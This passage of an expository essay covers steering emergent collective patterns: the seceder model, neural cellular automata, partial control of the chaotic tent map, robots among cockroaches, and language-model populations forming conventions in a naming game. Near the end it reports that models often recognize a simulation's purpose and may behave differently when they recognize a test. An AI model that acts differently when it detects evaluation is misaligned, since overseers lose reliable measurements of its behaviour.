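The second example is the *seceder model*, which Dittrich and three co-authors published in 2000. It has a population of $M$ numbers that all start at zero. The program repeatedly picks three members at random and finds the one furthest from their average. It copies that member with a small random change, and the copy replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. If the three are 2, 3 and 10, their average is 5, so the program copies the 10, and the copy might be 10.4.

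Since the rule rewards being different, one might expect the numbers to scatter. Instead they gather into clusters that move apart. To see why, suppose there are two distant clusters and one of them contains a share $s$ of the population. The program copies a member of that cluster if all three picks come from it, or if exactly one does, because the odd one out is always furthest from the average. The probability is

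$$s^3 + 3s(1-s)^2.$$

For $s = 0.1$ this is 0.244, so a cluster with a tenth of the population produces nearly a quarter of the offspring. The smaller cluster grows until the two are equal in size, when its advantage disappears.

*Dynamics of Multidimensional Secession* (Soulier and Halpin-Healy, 2002) analyses such equations for very large populations. If a small third cluster appears halfway between two equal ones, it produces 1.5 times its share of the offspring, so it grows. The outer clusters each settle at two fifths of the population and the middle one at one fifth. If the program picks four members at a time instead of three, the factor falls to 1, just too low for the third cluster to survive. In the paper's simulations with 512 members, picking three typically produced three clusters, and picking four typically produced two.

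So Dittrich and Kreyssig are not quite right that no analytical result connects the local rules with the number of clusters. But they wanted to control that number through population size, and the equations assume a population so large that its size no longer matters. Size does matter in small populations. Soulier, Arkus and Halpin-Healy found in *Diverging tendencies in multidimensional secession* that populations of three to six members mostly stay in one group.

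Dittrich and Kreyssig simulated populations of up to about 350 members and plotted the number of clusters against population size. A user who wants three clusters can then choose the population size that produced three on average, but cannot control where the clusters lie or which members belong to them.

This control is rather weak. The average number of clusters stayed below 4.5, and three is the norm even in large populations, so a user who wanted ten probably couldn't get them this way. The number at any moment can also differ from the average because, as Grönlund and Holme put it in *The networked seceder model*, the groups are born, produce new groups and die. In their version, the members are points in a network and population size has more effect. The number of groups grows roughly as the 0.4 power of the population, so doubling the population gives about a third more groups.

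Even so, the example is relevant to the argument that people cannot control what they can derive only by simulation. The designers could choose the number of clusters, even though they could not derive it for a given population size. Their control was more precise than that of the experimenters who scrambled the genes of Packard's creatures, who could raise the mutation rate but not choose its value.

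The designers can control the average number of clusters, but the only known way to find out where the clusters will be after 5,000 generations, or which of them will have died, is to run the program. The clusters are therefore still weakly emergent. Their average number may no longer be, because the designers' curve is a shortcut for predicting it.

Dittrich and Kreyssig also write that feedback offers no straightforward way to do the same, because it is unclear how a controller should raise or lower the number of clusters. This seems too pessimistic. A controller with access to the curve could count the clusters and enlarge the population when there are too few, though the effect would take many generations. They do suggest combining the two kinds of control.

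### Guided self-organization

This work belongs to the wider field of *guided self-organization*. Ay and colleagues' test allows outside influence only through the components' environment. Of Dittrich and Kreyssig's two examples, changing the rate at which each object vanishes fails the test, but changing the size of the seceder population passes because it leaves the reproduction rule unchanged. The test is better suited to influencing an existing system than to designing a new one, since somebody has to choose the first rules.

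A designer may do better with somewhat random rules than with strict ones. *Entropy Methods in Guided Self-Organisation* (Prokopenko and Gershenson, 2014) cites simulations by Gogolev and Marcenaro in which components try to reach agreement even though some are faulty. Noise and lost messages sometimes made agreement more robust.

Some designers can derive the rules mathematically. Claudius Gros, in *Generating functionals for guided self-organization*, starts from a quantity that should be small and works out local rules that tend to reduce it. One of his examples is a model neuron that turns an input $x$ into a firing rate

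$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{a(b-x)}}.$$

The threshold $b$ and the steepness $a$ are adjustable. The goal is a distribution $q(y)$, which specifies how much of its time the neuron should spend at each firing rate. If $p(y)$ is the actual distribution, the quantity to reduce is

$$F = \int p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,dy,$$

which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Gros's rules adjust $a$ and $b$ slowly, using only the neuron's present input and output. In a simulation with random input, the actual distribution came close to several different targets. When the target had two peaks, the neuron could match only one at a time, and if it adapted quickly enough it jumped between them.

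Gros uses calculus to translate the goal into local rules, which Dittrich and Kreyssig did by trial. But his goal describes a single neuron, so he avoids the difficult step of turning a pattern of the whole into rules for the parts. He accepts that no single method will suit all complex systems.

### When conditions or rules change

Nothing measures the result, so nothing detects when the translation has gone out of date. Suppose that warmer weather doubles the rate at which each object vanishes in the example with 100 objects. Ten still appear every minute, but the number now settles at 50. The local rules can recover from a loss of objects, but not from a change in their own rates. A simple feedback controller would also fall short of its target if objects began to leak away, but it would measure the shortfall. Engineers can add a term that grows until the error is gone. In *Requisite Variety,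 Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, Gershenson (2014) recommends feedforward control for predictable situations and feedback for less predictable ones.

Changing the goal can also cause trouble. Dittrich and Kreyssig changed the rules everywhere at once, but in a real distributed system some components would receive the new rules before others. This would do no harm on their grid. If half the fields had the new target, the grid would hold about 3,750 molecules until the rest caught up. But where components interact, the old and new rules may be incompatible, as they would be if a country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right one town at a time. Dittrich and Kreyssig warn that the system may then oscillate or become chaotic.

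### Learning the rules from the goal

In 2011 Dittrich and Kreyssig listed several ways to find local rules, such as deriving them by hand, copying nature, inverting experiments and simulating evolution, but they could offer no general theory. Trying every rule is infeasible, because a grid like the Game of Life, with two states and a three-by-three neighbourhood, has $2^{512}$ possible rules, according to *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026).

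Researchers now often use machine learning to find the rule. A *neural cellular automaton* is a grid of cells that all use the same small neural network in place of a fixed rule. *On Growth and Form, and Function* (2026) explains how to train one to grow a picture, such as an emoji. The program starts from a single cell, applies the network repeatedly, compares the colours on the grid with the target picture, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. After training, the picture grows from the single cell without further comparison with the target. *Neural Particle Automata* (2026) extends the method to particles that move and assemble into shapes.

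Training therefore does the job of the translator and automates the loop of guessing and revising rules that Fromm suggested. The goals can be demanding. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), compact networks of this kind tackle mazes, Sudoku and the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. The trained cells work without a central controller, but training them requires an error signal computed over the whole grid.

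Training has made rules much easier to find where a computer can simulate the system and score the result, but it hasn't produced the missing theory. The review *A New Kind of Network?* (2026) describes the research as still in its basic phase and leaves applying the existing theory of cellular automata to future work. Training can also find the wrong rule, because gradient descent, which adjusts the network, can produce any rule that fits the examples well enough, even one that doesn't hold generally. In *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI* (2025), the method struggled with tasks in which distant cells had to coordinate, because cells often changed before the information they needed had reached them.

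Learned rules still depend on conditions that the designer foresaw. *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (2026) tested rules for growing two pictures, a heart and a flower, and recommends training with damage if the rule will have to repair it. The results on timing are more encouraging, because every rule that trained successfully with cells updating at random moments still matched its target picture when the random updating was switched off. But the cells all shared one rule, so this doesn't show what happens when old and new rules are mixed.

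Slezak and Hagh (2026) write in *Local Rules for Directing the Emergence of Global Properties in Complex Structures* that a general method of designing local rules for builders of physical structures "remains entirely lacking". They propose one and test it on simulated caterpillars that lay threads of silk. The caterpillars first build at random, in 100 separate runs, to show what values of a property are achievable. With random building, even caterpillars that could see across the whole building site covered only about 85 per cent of it. If the target is out of reach or the runs differ too much, the designer changes the rules to make useful actions more frequent or more effective. For example, a caterpillar can estimate how much of the area around it is already covered and move on instead of building there.

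Slezak and Hagh count a rule as successful only if

$$|Q^* - \bar{Q}| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma_Q \le \sigma_Q^*,$$

where $Q^*$ is the target, $\bar{Q}$ the average over the runs, $\sigma_Q$ their standard deviation, and $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma_Q^*$ the tolerances. The second condition matters because a rule can be right on average and wrong in most runs, which the seceder curve does not rule out. By this standard they could steer the covered area, the density of threads and the curvature of the advancing edge. Their procedure is systematic, but a person still has to think of the changes to the rules.

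The learned pictures also leave less to the components than the seceder's clusters do. Someone who trains a grid to grow an emoji has specified the colour of every cell, so any novelty in the finished picture is a mistake. The cells still produce the picture by responding to their neighbours, but the network's parameters must contain much of the information about it. Designers can also put some of that information into the starting state. *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation* (2026) trains a rule and a starting pattern together, and the results are more robust than when the rule must encode all the information. But a more detailed starting pattern leaves less for the cells to organize, and if it were already the finished picture, they would only have to preserve it.

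## A chaotic system kept in bounds but not predicted

A designer who chooses rules by simulation relies on the real system behaving like the simulated one. A system is *chaotic* if it follows fixed rules but small differences in its state grow exponentially. Nobody can measure the state exactly, so long forecasts of the system's path fail even when the rules are known perfectly.

Researchers have controlled chaotic systems either by forcing them onto a regular path or just by keeping them within a region.

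### Ending the chaos

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) uses the fact that a chaotic system typically has infinitely many *periodic orbits*, which are paths that repeat exactly. These orbits are unstable, so the system drifts away from any that it comes near. An engineer picks an orbit that gives good performance and waits until the system approaches it unaided. She then slightly adjusts one setting at each step, so that the next state falls where the system's own motion carries it towards the orbit. Small adjustments are enough because the orbit already exists, but the smaller they are, the longer she has to wait for the system to come close enough.

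The method works without equations, since researchers can use experimental records to find the orbits and how the system moves near them. But it ends the chaos, because once the system is on the orbit, its state at every later step is predictable unless strong noise knocks it off. A critic can fairly object that the system being controlled is no longer unpredictable.

### A map from which almost everything escapes

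The other method is *partial control*. Aguirre, d'Ovidio and Sanjuán (2004), in *Controlling chaotic transients*, present it as a game between an adversary and a protagonist, who can keep the game going but never win it. In each round, the adversary disturbs the system, and the protagonist sees the disturbance and then makes a smaller correction.

Their example is the *tent map*, named after the shape of its graph. Rescaled to the interval from 0 to 1, it is

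$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x \le \tfrac12,\\ 3(1-x) & \text{if } x > \tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

The state is a single number $x$, and each step replaces it with $f(x)$. Small differences triple at every step, so an error of one billionth grows to more than a third of the interval in 18 steps.

From any point in the middle third, the state jumps above 1 and never returns. Starting at 0.5, for example, it goes to 1.5, then to −1.5, then to −4.5. A third of the remaining starting points escape at each step, so a fraction $(2/3)^n$ remains after $n$ steps, or about 0.03 per cent after 20.

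Now add a disturbance $\xi_n$ and a correction $u_n$:

$$x_{n+1} = f(x_n) + \xi_n + u_n.$$

Suppose the disturbance $\xi_n$ can be up to 0.15 in either direction, while the correction $u_n$ can be at most 1/9, or about 0.111. The controller measures $f(x_n) + \xi_n$ before choosing $u_n$.

### Four safe points

The controller can keep the state inside for ever by returning it to one of four points at every step: 1/18, 5/18, 13/18 and 17/18. The map sends these points to only two places:

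$$f\left(\tfrac{1}{18}\right) = f\left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right) = \tfrac{3}{18} = \tfrac16, \qquad f\left(\tfrac{5}{18}\right) = f\left(\tfrac{13}{18}\right) = \tfrac{15}{18} = \tfrac56.$$

The first place, 3/18, is exactly halfway between the safe points 1/18 and 5/18, at a distance of 1/9 from each. The second, 15/18, is halfway between 13/18 and 17/18. A disturbance therefore pushes the state towards one safe point of a pair, and the correction needed to reach that point has size

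$$|u_n| = \left|\,|\xi_n| - \tfrac19\,\right|.$$

The correction is 1/9 with no disturbance and zero with a disturbance of 1/9. With the largest disturbance, 0.15, the state overshoots the safe point by about 0.039, and the controller has to pull it back by that much. So the correction never exceeds 1/9. It returns the state to a safe point, so the same argument applies to every later step. The disturbed state stays in the interval even before the correction, because 1/6 − 0.15 is above 0 and 5/6 + 0.15 is below 1.

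Four steps of one possible run look like this:

| Start | After the map | Disturbance | Disturbed state | Correction | Next safe point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/18 | 0.833 | +0.06 | 0.893 | +0.051 | 17/18 |
| 17/18 | 0.167 | −0.10 | 0.067 | −0.011 | 1/18 |
| 1/18 | 0.167 | +0.02 | 0.187 | +0.091 | 5/18 |
| 5/18 | 0.833 | −0.14 | 0.693 | +0.029 | 13/18 |

If the first disturbance had been −0.06, the controller would have had to send the state to 13/18 instead of 17/18. The map would then have taken it to 5/6 instead of 1/6, and the run would have continued differently. The disturbance determines which point of a pair the controller must use, because reaching the further one takes a correction of $1/9 + |\xi_n|$, which is over the limit unless the disturbance is exactly zero.

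The signs of the disturbances therefore determine the path. If the signs are as random as coin tosses, a forecaster can narrow the next state down to two points, but two steps ahead all four points are equally likely, wherever the state is now. Twenty steps allow $2^{20}$ different paths, more than a million, and all of them stay between 0 and 1.

Making the state follow a chosen path would take a stronger controller. The tent map has a fixed point at 3/4, since $f(3/4) = 3/4$. To hold the state there, a controller would have to cancel every disturbance completely, with corrections of up to 0.15. If it could correct by only 1/9, the largest disturbance would leave the state 0.039 away from 3/4, and the map would triple that to 0.117 before the next disturbance arrived. Das and Yorke (2015) make the point more generally in *Avoiding extremes using Partial Control*: a controller weaker than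 the disturbances cannot follow a chosen unstable trajectory. Aguirre and colleagues suggest calling the effect of such a controller "influence" rather than control, although it is control in the sense of keeping a quantity within a range.

The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the disturbances, but it requires a known limit on their size. Aguirre and colleagues note that survival is not guaranteed under Gaussian noise, which can occasionally be arbitrarily large.

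### Larger safe sets

With so few safe points, little of the original chaos remains. At each step, the controller removes small differences that would otherwise triple. Two runs that start at 1/18 and 17/18 and receive the same disturbance are identical one step later. All the irregularity comes from the disturbances. Without them, a controller that always corrected upwards would soon make the state alternate between 5/18 and 17/18.

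The four points are a small example of a *safe set*. A set is safe if, from any state in it and after any permitted disturbance, some permitted correction leads back into the set. Combining two safe sets gives another safe set, so there is a largest one. Sabuco, Zambrano and colleagues (2012), in *Finding safety in partially controllable chaotic systems*, introduced a general procedure for finding it, the *sculpting algorithm*, which starts with the whole region and cuts away unsafe states. Capeáns and Sanjuan (2024), in *Partial Control and Beyond*, describe the steps, which for this tent map are as follows:

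1. Enlarge the current set by 1/9 on every side. This gives the states from which a correction can reach it.
2. Shrink the result by 0.15 on every side. This gives the states that remain within reach after any disturbance.
3. Keep only those states in the current set that the map sends into the shrunken set.
4. Repeat until nothing more has to go.

The first round enlarges the unit interval to run from −0.111 to 1.111 and then shrinks it to run from 0.039 to 0.961. The states that the map sends there lie between 0.013 and 0.320 or between 0.680 and 0.987. The second round cuts each of these pieces in two, and later rounds trim the edges. What remains is

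$$[0.019,\ 0.092] \cup [0.242,\ 0.314] \cup [0.686,\ 0.758] \cup [0.908,\ 0.981].$$

Each of the four safe points is the centre of one of these intervals, which together cover 29 per cent of the unit interval.

The other 71 per cent is within bounds, but the controller can't guarantee survival from there. The clearest case is the state 0.5, which the map sends to 1.5, too far for a correction of 1/9 to bring it back. The corridor in an engineered system may also contain acceptable states that lead out of it faster than the controller can respond. If so, a controller that waits for the system to leave the corridor acts too late.

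The larger set allows more of the original motion. If the disturbed state lands inside one of the intervals, it needs no correction, and small differences keep tripling. *Partially controlling transient chaos in the Lorenz equations*, a 2016 paper that applies the method to a well-known chaotic system with three variables, describes the chaotic behaviour as preserved. On the tent map this is only partly true. A controller that moves stray states to the nearest edge of the set makes some different states identical, so how much chaos remains depends on how often it has to act. The larger set also gives the controller some choice. For instance, it can move a disturbed state between 0.131 and 0.203 into either of the two intervals on the left.

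A safe set made of intervals can also work with weaker corrections than one made of isolated points, because the gaps between the intervals are smaller. For disturbances of up to 0.05, *Beyond partial control* (Capeáns and Sanjuán, 2021) computes a safe set of eight small pieces for which corrections of up to 0.03 are enough. A theorem stated by Aguirre and colleagues puts the minimum at 1/27, or about 0.037, which is therefore too high. For disturbances of up to 0.15, a safe set of four intervals needs corrections of only about 0.087. Capeáns and Sanjuán also show that the state need not start in the safe set. In their example, larger corrections at the beginning bring any state in the unit interval into the set within six steps.

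Das and Yorke use a lopsided tent map as a toy model of economic growth, in which a growth rate below 0.5 counts as a crash. With disturbances of up to 0.05 and corrections of up to 0.04, a safe set of three intervals keeps the rate above 0.57 forever. If the limit on corrections falls below about 0.0357, there is no safe set, and avoiding a crash can no longer be guaranteed.

### How far the result reaches

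The tent map shows that an unpredictable system can still be controlled. It is a more direct example than the R-pentomino, whose bound holds without intervention, because the tent map's state would almost certainly escape if the controller stopped. The control does rely on some prediction, since the designer needs the equation to find the safe set, but this only involves calculating what could happen in one step from every possible state, not forecasting the path.

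The result is less useful to a critic who cares about emergence. A chaotic map is one system with a known equation, not a collective. It has no components that could interact to form a pattern or make local choices that the controller could take away. Nothing new arises in it either, since every possible outcome is a number between 0 and 1. Even in *Two-player Yorke's game of survival in chaotic transients* (Alfaro, Capeáns and Sanjuán, 2025), where two players with opposite aims act on a map, the players compete over a single number.

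### More variables and learned models

The method is hard to extend to a collective because the standard algorithms check a grid of states. *On the Generalisation of Koopman Representations for Chaotic System Control* (Hjikakou, Cardenas Cartagena and Sabatelli, 2025) used 27,000 grid points for the three variables of the Lorenz equations, equivalent to 30 along each axis. At the same resolution, a collective of 100 components with two variables each would need $30^{200}$ points, or about $10^{295}$.

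Researchers have therefore tried to learn the answer from data, usually by estimating the *safety function*, which gives for each state the smallest limit on corrections that would still keep the system in bounds forever. In *AI-Driven Control of Chaos*, Valle, Capeans and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to estimate this function for one-dimensional maps from samples of escaping paths. The transformer doesn't need the map's equation, but its most accurate version was slower than the classical algorithm, taking 3.8 seconds per function compared with 0.75.

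The network's mean squared error was about 0.0002, or a typical error of about 0.015, which is large when the whole correction may be only 0.03. If the network underestimates the required correction, the system can escape. Valle and colleagues therefore penalized underestimates ten times as heavily in training, but the network still marked some unsafe states as safe.

Results for three variables are similarly incomplete. In *Controlling Transient Chaos in the Lorenz System with Machine Learning* (2025), a learned safety function kept the system in its chaotic region but tended to need larger corrections than the classical one. Hjikakou and colleagues estimated the safety function from learned representations of the system but did not run a controller. In *From Basins to safe sets* (2026), Valle, Wagemakers and Sanjuán still list higher dimensions as an open problem and consider classical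 methods essential for rigorous guarantees.

The nearest case with many interacting units uses a different method. Bialonski, Ansmann and Kantz (2015), in *Data-driven prediction and prevention of extreme events*, simulated a chain of 100 units, each a simplified model of a nerve cell connected to its neighbours. Most of the time the units oscillate weakly, but occasionally one or a few become strongly excited and the excitation spreads along the chain. The program used only earlier recordings and the pattern of connections, with no equations. Every 10 time units it searched the recordings for similar situations and used them to forecast the next 30. If it forecast an outbreak, it slightly nudged the unit where the outbreak would start, and sometimes one or two others.

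No outbreak occurred in 204,000 time units, although about 31 would have been expected without the nudges, a difference far too large to be luck. The program forecast 262 outbreaks, of which 74 were false alarms. It could correctly forecast only about a quarter of outbreaks a full 30 time units ahead, but it had up to three chances to catch each one. The units otherwise followed their own rules, so a few local nudges suppressed an unwanted collective pattern and left most of the local behaviour alone. Unlike the tent map, the chain has no proven safe set, and its controller depends on short forecasts that sometimes fail.

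## Steering a group through a few of its members

The program that kept the simulated nerve cells from firing together acted from outside the group. Someone can also influence a group from inside by adding a few members that respond to the others much as ordinary members do but have their own preference. Researchers have tried this with cockroaches and language models.

### Robots among cockroaches

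Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007), in *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, studied how American cockroaches pick a place to rest. They put 16 at a time into a round arena one metre across with two shelters, plastic discs hung just above the floor, each with room for the whole group. After three hours most of the cockroaches had usually gathered under the same shelter, and if one was darker, they usually chose it.

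No cockroach compares the shelters. Each wanders about and comes across both equally often, however dark they are. What differs is how soon it leaves again. The rate at which a cockroach leaves a shelter is roughly

$$Q = \frac{\theta}{1 + \rho\left(\dfrac{x + r}{S}\right)^2},$$

where $x$ is the number of cockroaches under the shelter and $r$ the number of robots. $S$ is the number of cockroaches that would fit (about 30), and $\rho$ measures how strongly company makes a cockroach stay. Darkness enters only through $\theta$, which is about a fifth lower for the dark shelter.

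The presence of other cockroaches affects how long a cockroach stays under a shelter much more than darkness does. On average, a cockroach stayed under the lighter shelter for about 15 seconds when alone, but for more than five minutes when six were there. A shelter that happens to have more cockroaches therefore loses fewer of them, and its lead grows. The darker shelter has an advantage, but a few chance arrivals can put the lighter one ahead. In 30 trials without robots, the cockroaches made a clear choice in 22, and in six of those they chose the lighter shelter.

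The robots were not shaped like cockroaches and took up about twice as much floor, but they wore filter paper soaked in cockroach scent. Cockroaches stayed in contact with each other for 9.5 seconds on average, with a scented robot for 7.5 seconds, and with an unscented robot for 2.5 seconds. Each robot followed the same kind of leaving rule as the cockroaches and counted both cockroaches and robots. Halloy and colleagues then set the robots' two values of $\theta$ so that they stayed longer under the lighter shelter.

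When four of these robots replaced four cockroaches, the group chose the lighter shelter in 61 per cent of the trials that ended in a choice, compared with 27 per cent without robots. In the other 39 per cent, the cockroaches drew the robots into the darker shelter, because the robots' rule also made them stay where the others were.

The summary of the experiment describes a pattern "not observed in [the robots'] absence". This is too strong, because cockroaches on their own sometimes chose the lighter shelter too. The robots changed how often this happened, but the size of the change is uncertain because there were little more than twenty choices in each condition.

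The robots also differed somewhat from ordinary members of the group. By the researchers' figures, a robot alone under its preferred shelter would stay for nearly two minutes, several times as long as a cockroach. In a separate test with two identical dark shelters, where the robots preferred darkness as cockroaches do, mixed groups made a clear choice in 28 of 30 trials and cockroaches alone in 20. The robots' longer stays may explain the difference.

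A simpler lure also works. When the researchers left a motionless scented robot under one shelter and an unscented one under the other, at least 80 per cent of the cockroaches ended up with the scented robot in about two thirds of the trials. The researchers object that a person has then chosen the shelter, since a motionless robot stays where somebody put it. A person also chose what the mobile robots would favour, but the cockroaches could overrule those robots and often did.

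### How few can lead a moving group

Four robots in a group of 16 make up a quarter of it. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, used a simulation to find out how few members can lead. Each simulated animal turns away from any neighbour that is too close. If none is, it moves towards its neighbours and lines up with them. Call the direction that results from these rules $\hat{d}$. A few *informed* animals also have a preferred direction $g$, perhaps towards food, and they head in the direction

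$$d' = \frac{\hat{d} + \omega g}{|\hat{d} + \omega g|}.$$

The weight $\omega$ sets how strongly the preference influences an informed animal. At zero the animal only follows its neighbours, and above one it mostly follows its preference. The other animals have no preference and cannot tell which of their neighbours are informed.

Larger groups needed a smaller share of informed members to travel accurately in those members' preferred direction. Couzin and colleagues compare this with honeybees, where about 5 per cent of a swarm can guide the rest to a new nest. With five informed animals in a group of 50, raising $\omega$, the strength of their preference, made the group more accurate but also more likely to break up, as the leaders left the others behind. To keep their followers, leaders have to give way to them to some extent, as the robots did.

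Informed animals can also disagree. If their preferred directions are close together, the group goes between them. If the directions are far apart, the group tends to take the one with more supporters, even when only six animals in a group of 100 want one direction, five want the other, and none of the eleven knows which side is larger.

### A convention with no leader

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also form groups whose members respond only to one another. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of one model play a *naming game*. The experiment, which appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025, works as follows:

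1. A program picks two agents at random and shows each a list of ten letters, shuffled separately for each agent.
2. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's next prompt includes the choices and results of its last five games.

The prompt describes a game between two players. It doesn't mention a population, and nobody earns anything for agreement across the whole group.

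The researchers tested four models, all now several generations old: three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, the agents settled on a single letter, and with three of the four they did so within about 15 rounds of play. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement. Agents may not even need points to agree. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), 24 copies of GPT-4o agreed on one of three labels without any reward.

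A group can favour a letter that its members do not favour when tested individually. When the only letters were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 5,079 times out of 10,000, which is consistent with no preference, but all 40 populations settled on M.

Early on, an agent whose letter has just matched its partner's nearly always repeats it, and an agent whose letter has not matched usually switches to its partner's. If agents always did this, a Q-player and an M-player who met would swap letters, so the number of agents playing each letter would never change and no convention could form.

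So the convention depends on departures from this rule, and they were lopsided. Take an agent that has matched on Q and then met an M-player. In its third game it switched to M 93.6 per cent of the time. An agent that had matched on M and then met a Q-player stayed with M 15.9 per cent of the time. When two such agents meet, the expected number of M's they play next is

$$0.936 + 0.159 = 1.095,$$

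where a plain swap would give exactly 1. Small gains like this add up over many meetings. In their second game the agents had leaned, if anything, towards Q, so a tester who stopped there would have predicted the wrong convention.

The effect varies between models. Populations of Claude agents chose one letter 26 times and the other 14 times, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) supports the wider claim, finding that interaction can strengthen the biases of single agents, override them or introduce new ones.

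### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to change conventions that already existed. They gave every agent a memory of successful games with one letter, then added a *committed minority*, a few agents that always played the other letter. The whole population switched to the minority's letter if the number of committed agents was above a critical level; otherwise, the two letters coexisted.

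| Model | Agents | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

In a similar experiment with people, the critical share was about 25 per cent. The share for models varied widely around that figure. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q with no committed agents, while overturning M among Llama 2 agents took 16 committed agents, a majority of the population.

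These figures are rough because one agent in 24 is 4 per cent of the population, and each threshold rests on ten runs, or three for Llama 3, which also had a shorter memory. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with four other models, found that the critical share can vary from run to run in small populations but settles at a fixed value in large ones. This differs from Couzin's moving groups, where the share needed falls as the group grows.

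The share of agents needed to change a group's convention depends heavily on which two conventions are competing. Among agents running a DeepSeek model, 3 per cent could replace one convention with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. Flint and colleagues also found that a smaller minority can sometimes succeed by first moving the population to a third convention.

A member's position in the group also matters. In the original game any agent could meet any other, which is unlikely where agents have regular contacts. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed up to 100,000 agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. Running a language model for every game would have cost too much, so the simulated agents drew their words from probabilities that *Group size effects and collective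 misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* had already extracted from four models, with one set for every possible history.

The most uneven network had 10,000 agents, most with fewer than ten neighbours and a few with up to 100. The median critical minority was about 260 agents if they occupied the best-connected positions, 1,600 if they were scattered at random, and nearly 3,500 if they had the fewest connections. This order held in every condition tested, though the numbers varied widely between models and word pairs.

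Changing the network can redirect a group even if it has no committed members. When all 10,000 agents could meet one another, populations based on GPT-4o always settled on "she" rather than "he". When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, 95 per cent of populations settled on "he". Such reversals occurred in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, so a designer could not rely on causing one. But a designer who decides which agents can communicate may change the outcome unintentionally.

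### Whether the models only recognize the game

The training data of language models probably includes the large scientific literature on naming games. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the agents may be reproducing results from that literature. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, but still many, correctly predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code limits an agent's options to the word that last matched, which would make repeating it trivial.

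In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues report that when they asked models whether they were facing one player or a population, the models always answered one player. An agent following the advice to keep repeating its first success would hinder wider agreement, since different pairs succeed with different letters. A model reciting a known result should not give up an established convention because a few agents keep playing another letter.

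The reply is convincing about the choice of letter and the reversals, because no textbook contains either. It is less convincing about the local rule, because a model could well have learned from its training data to repeat what worked and to copy a partner after a failure. But the swapping argument shows that this rule, followed strictly with two letters, produces no convention.

For control, it also matters little whether the rule came from evolution, as in the cockroaches, or from engineers, as in the robots. The convention is emergent in the sense used here if no agent's rule or prompt states it or includes an instruction for the population to agree on M.

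Later work gives a better reason for caution. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a naming game with 24 agents, which seemed to agree without negotiating. This was partly because all of them had seen the names in the same order and tended to favour the same ones. When each agent had its own shuffled list, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took one and a half to two and a half times as long, and the eighth no longer reached it reliably.

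This doesn't undermine the earlier result, since Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the letters from the start. The formation of conventions was the only finding that Bin Tareaf graded "robust" in an audit of 12 models. Even so, one model stopped forming conventions when each agent's character was described in a table instead of a sentence.

Newer models may recognize experiments more often. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reviews 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models. Six recent models identified a simulation's purpose from its instructions in 65.2 per cent of cases. An earlier check with older models gave 50.8 per cent, but it covered only 39 papers, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. In the paper's repeats of five experiments under stricter conditions, the reported effects often disappeared or reversed.

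The review is mainly about whether such simulations reveal anything about people, which is a separate question from whether the agents form conventions among themselves. But if agents behave differently when they recognize a test, critical shares measured in a naming game may be a poor guide to how agents behave in other tasks.

### Redirected by the group itself

The group pattern survives both interventions, whereas the noise that dispersed Richter's hens succeeded by breaking up the cluster. The cockroaches still rest together, but under a different shelter, and the agents still share a letter, but a different one. The twelve cockroaches wander, settle and leave by the same rule as before, and the uncommitted agents still choose based on their last few games. Both interventions pass Ay and colleagues' test because they change only whom the other members meet.

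The failures are evidence that the group still makes the choice. If the robots had dictated the outcome, the group would not have ended up under the dark shelter in 39 per cent of cases. Likewise, a committed minority below the critical size keeps playing its letter but does not convert the rest.

On the ring of cars, the wave came back as soon as a human driver took over, so the smooth flow had depended on the controlled car. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested whether a convention lasts without committed agents. They started populations in full agreement on one letter, and the agreement lasted in every case except that of Llama 3.1 agents on Q. So once a population has adopted a new convention, the committed agents could normally leave and the others would keep it. Halloy and colleagues report no test in which they removed the robots after the group had settled.

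Of the cases so far, these most clearly show someone redirecting a collective pattern that the group then keeps producing. Anyone who thinks a controlled pattern cannot come from the components would have to explain how the agents maintain the new convention with no controller present. The example is weaker when many of the agents are committed. With 16 of 24 committed, most of the pattern is their own behaviour.

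The control is also imprecise. Four robots made the group more likely to choose the lighter shelter but could not guarantee it. A committed minority above the critical size is more reliable, but somebody has to measure that size for each model and each pair of conventions.

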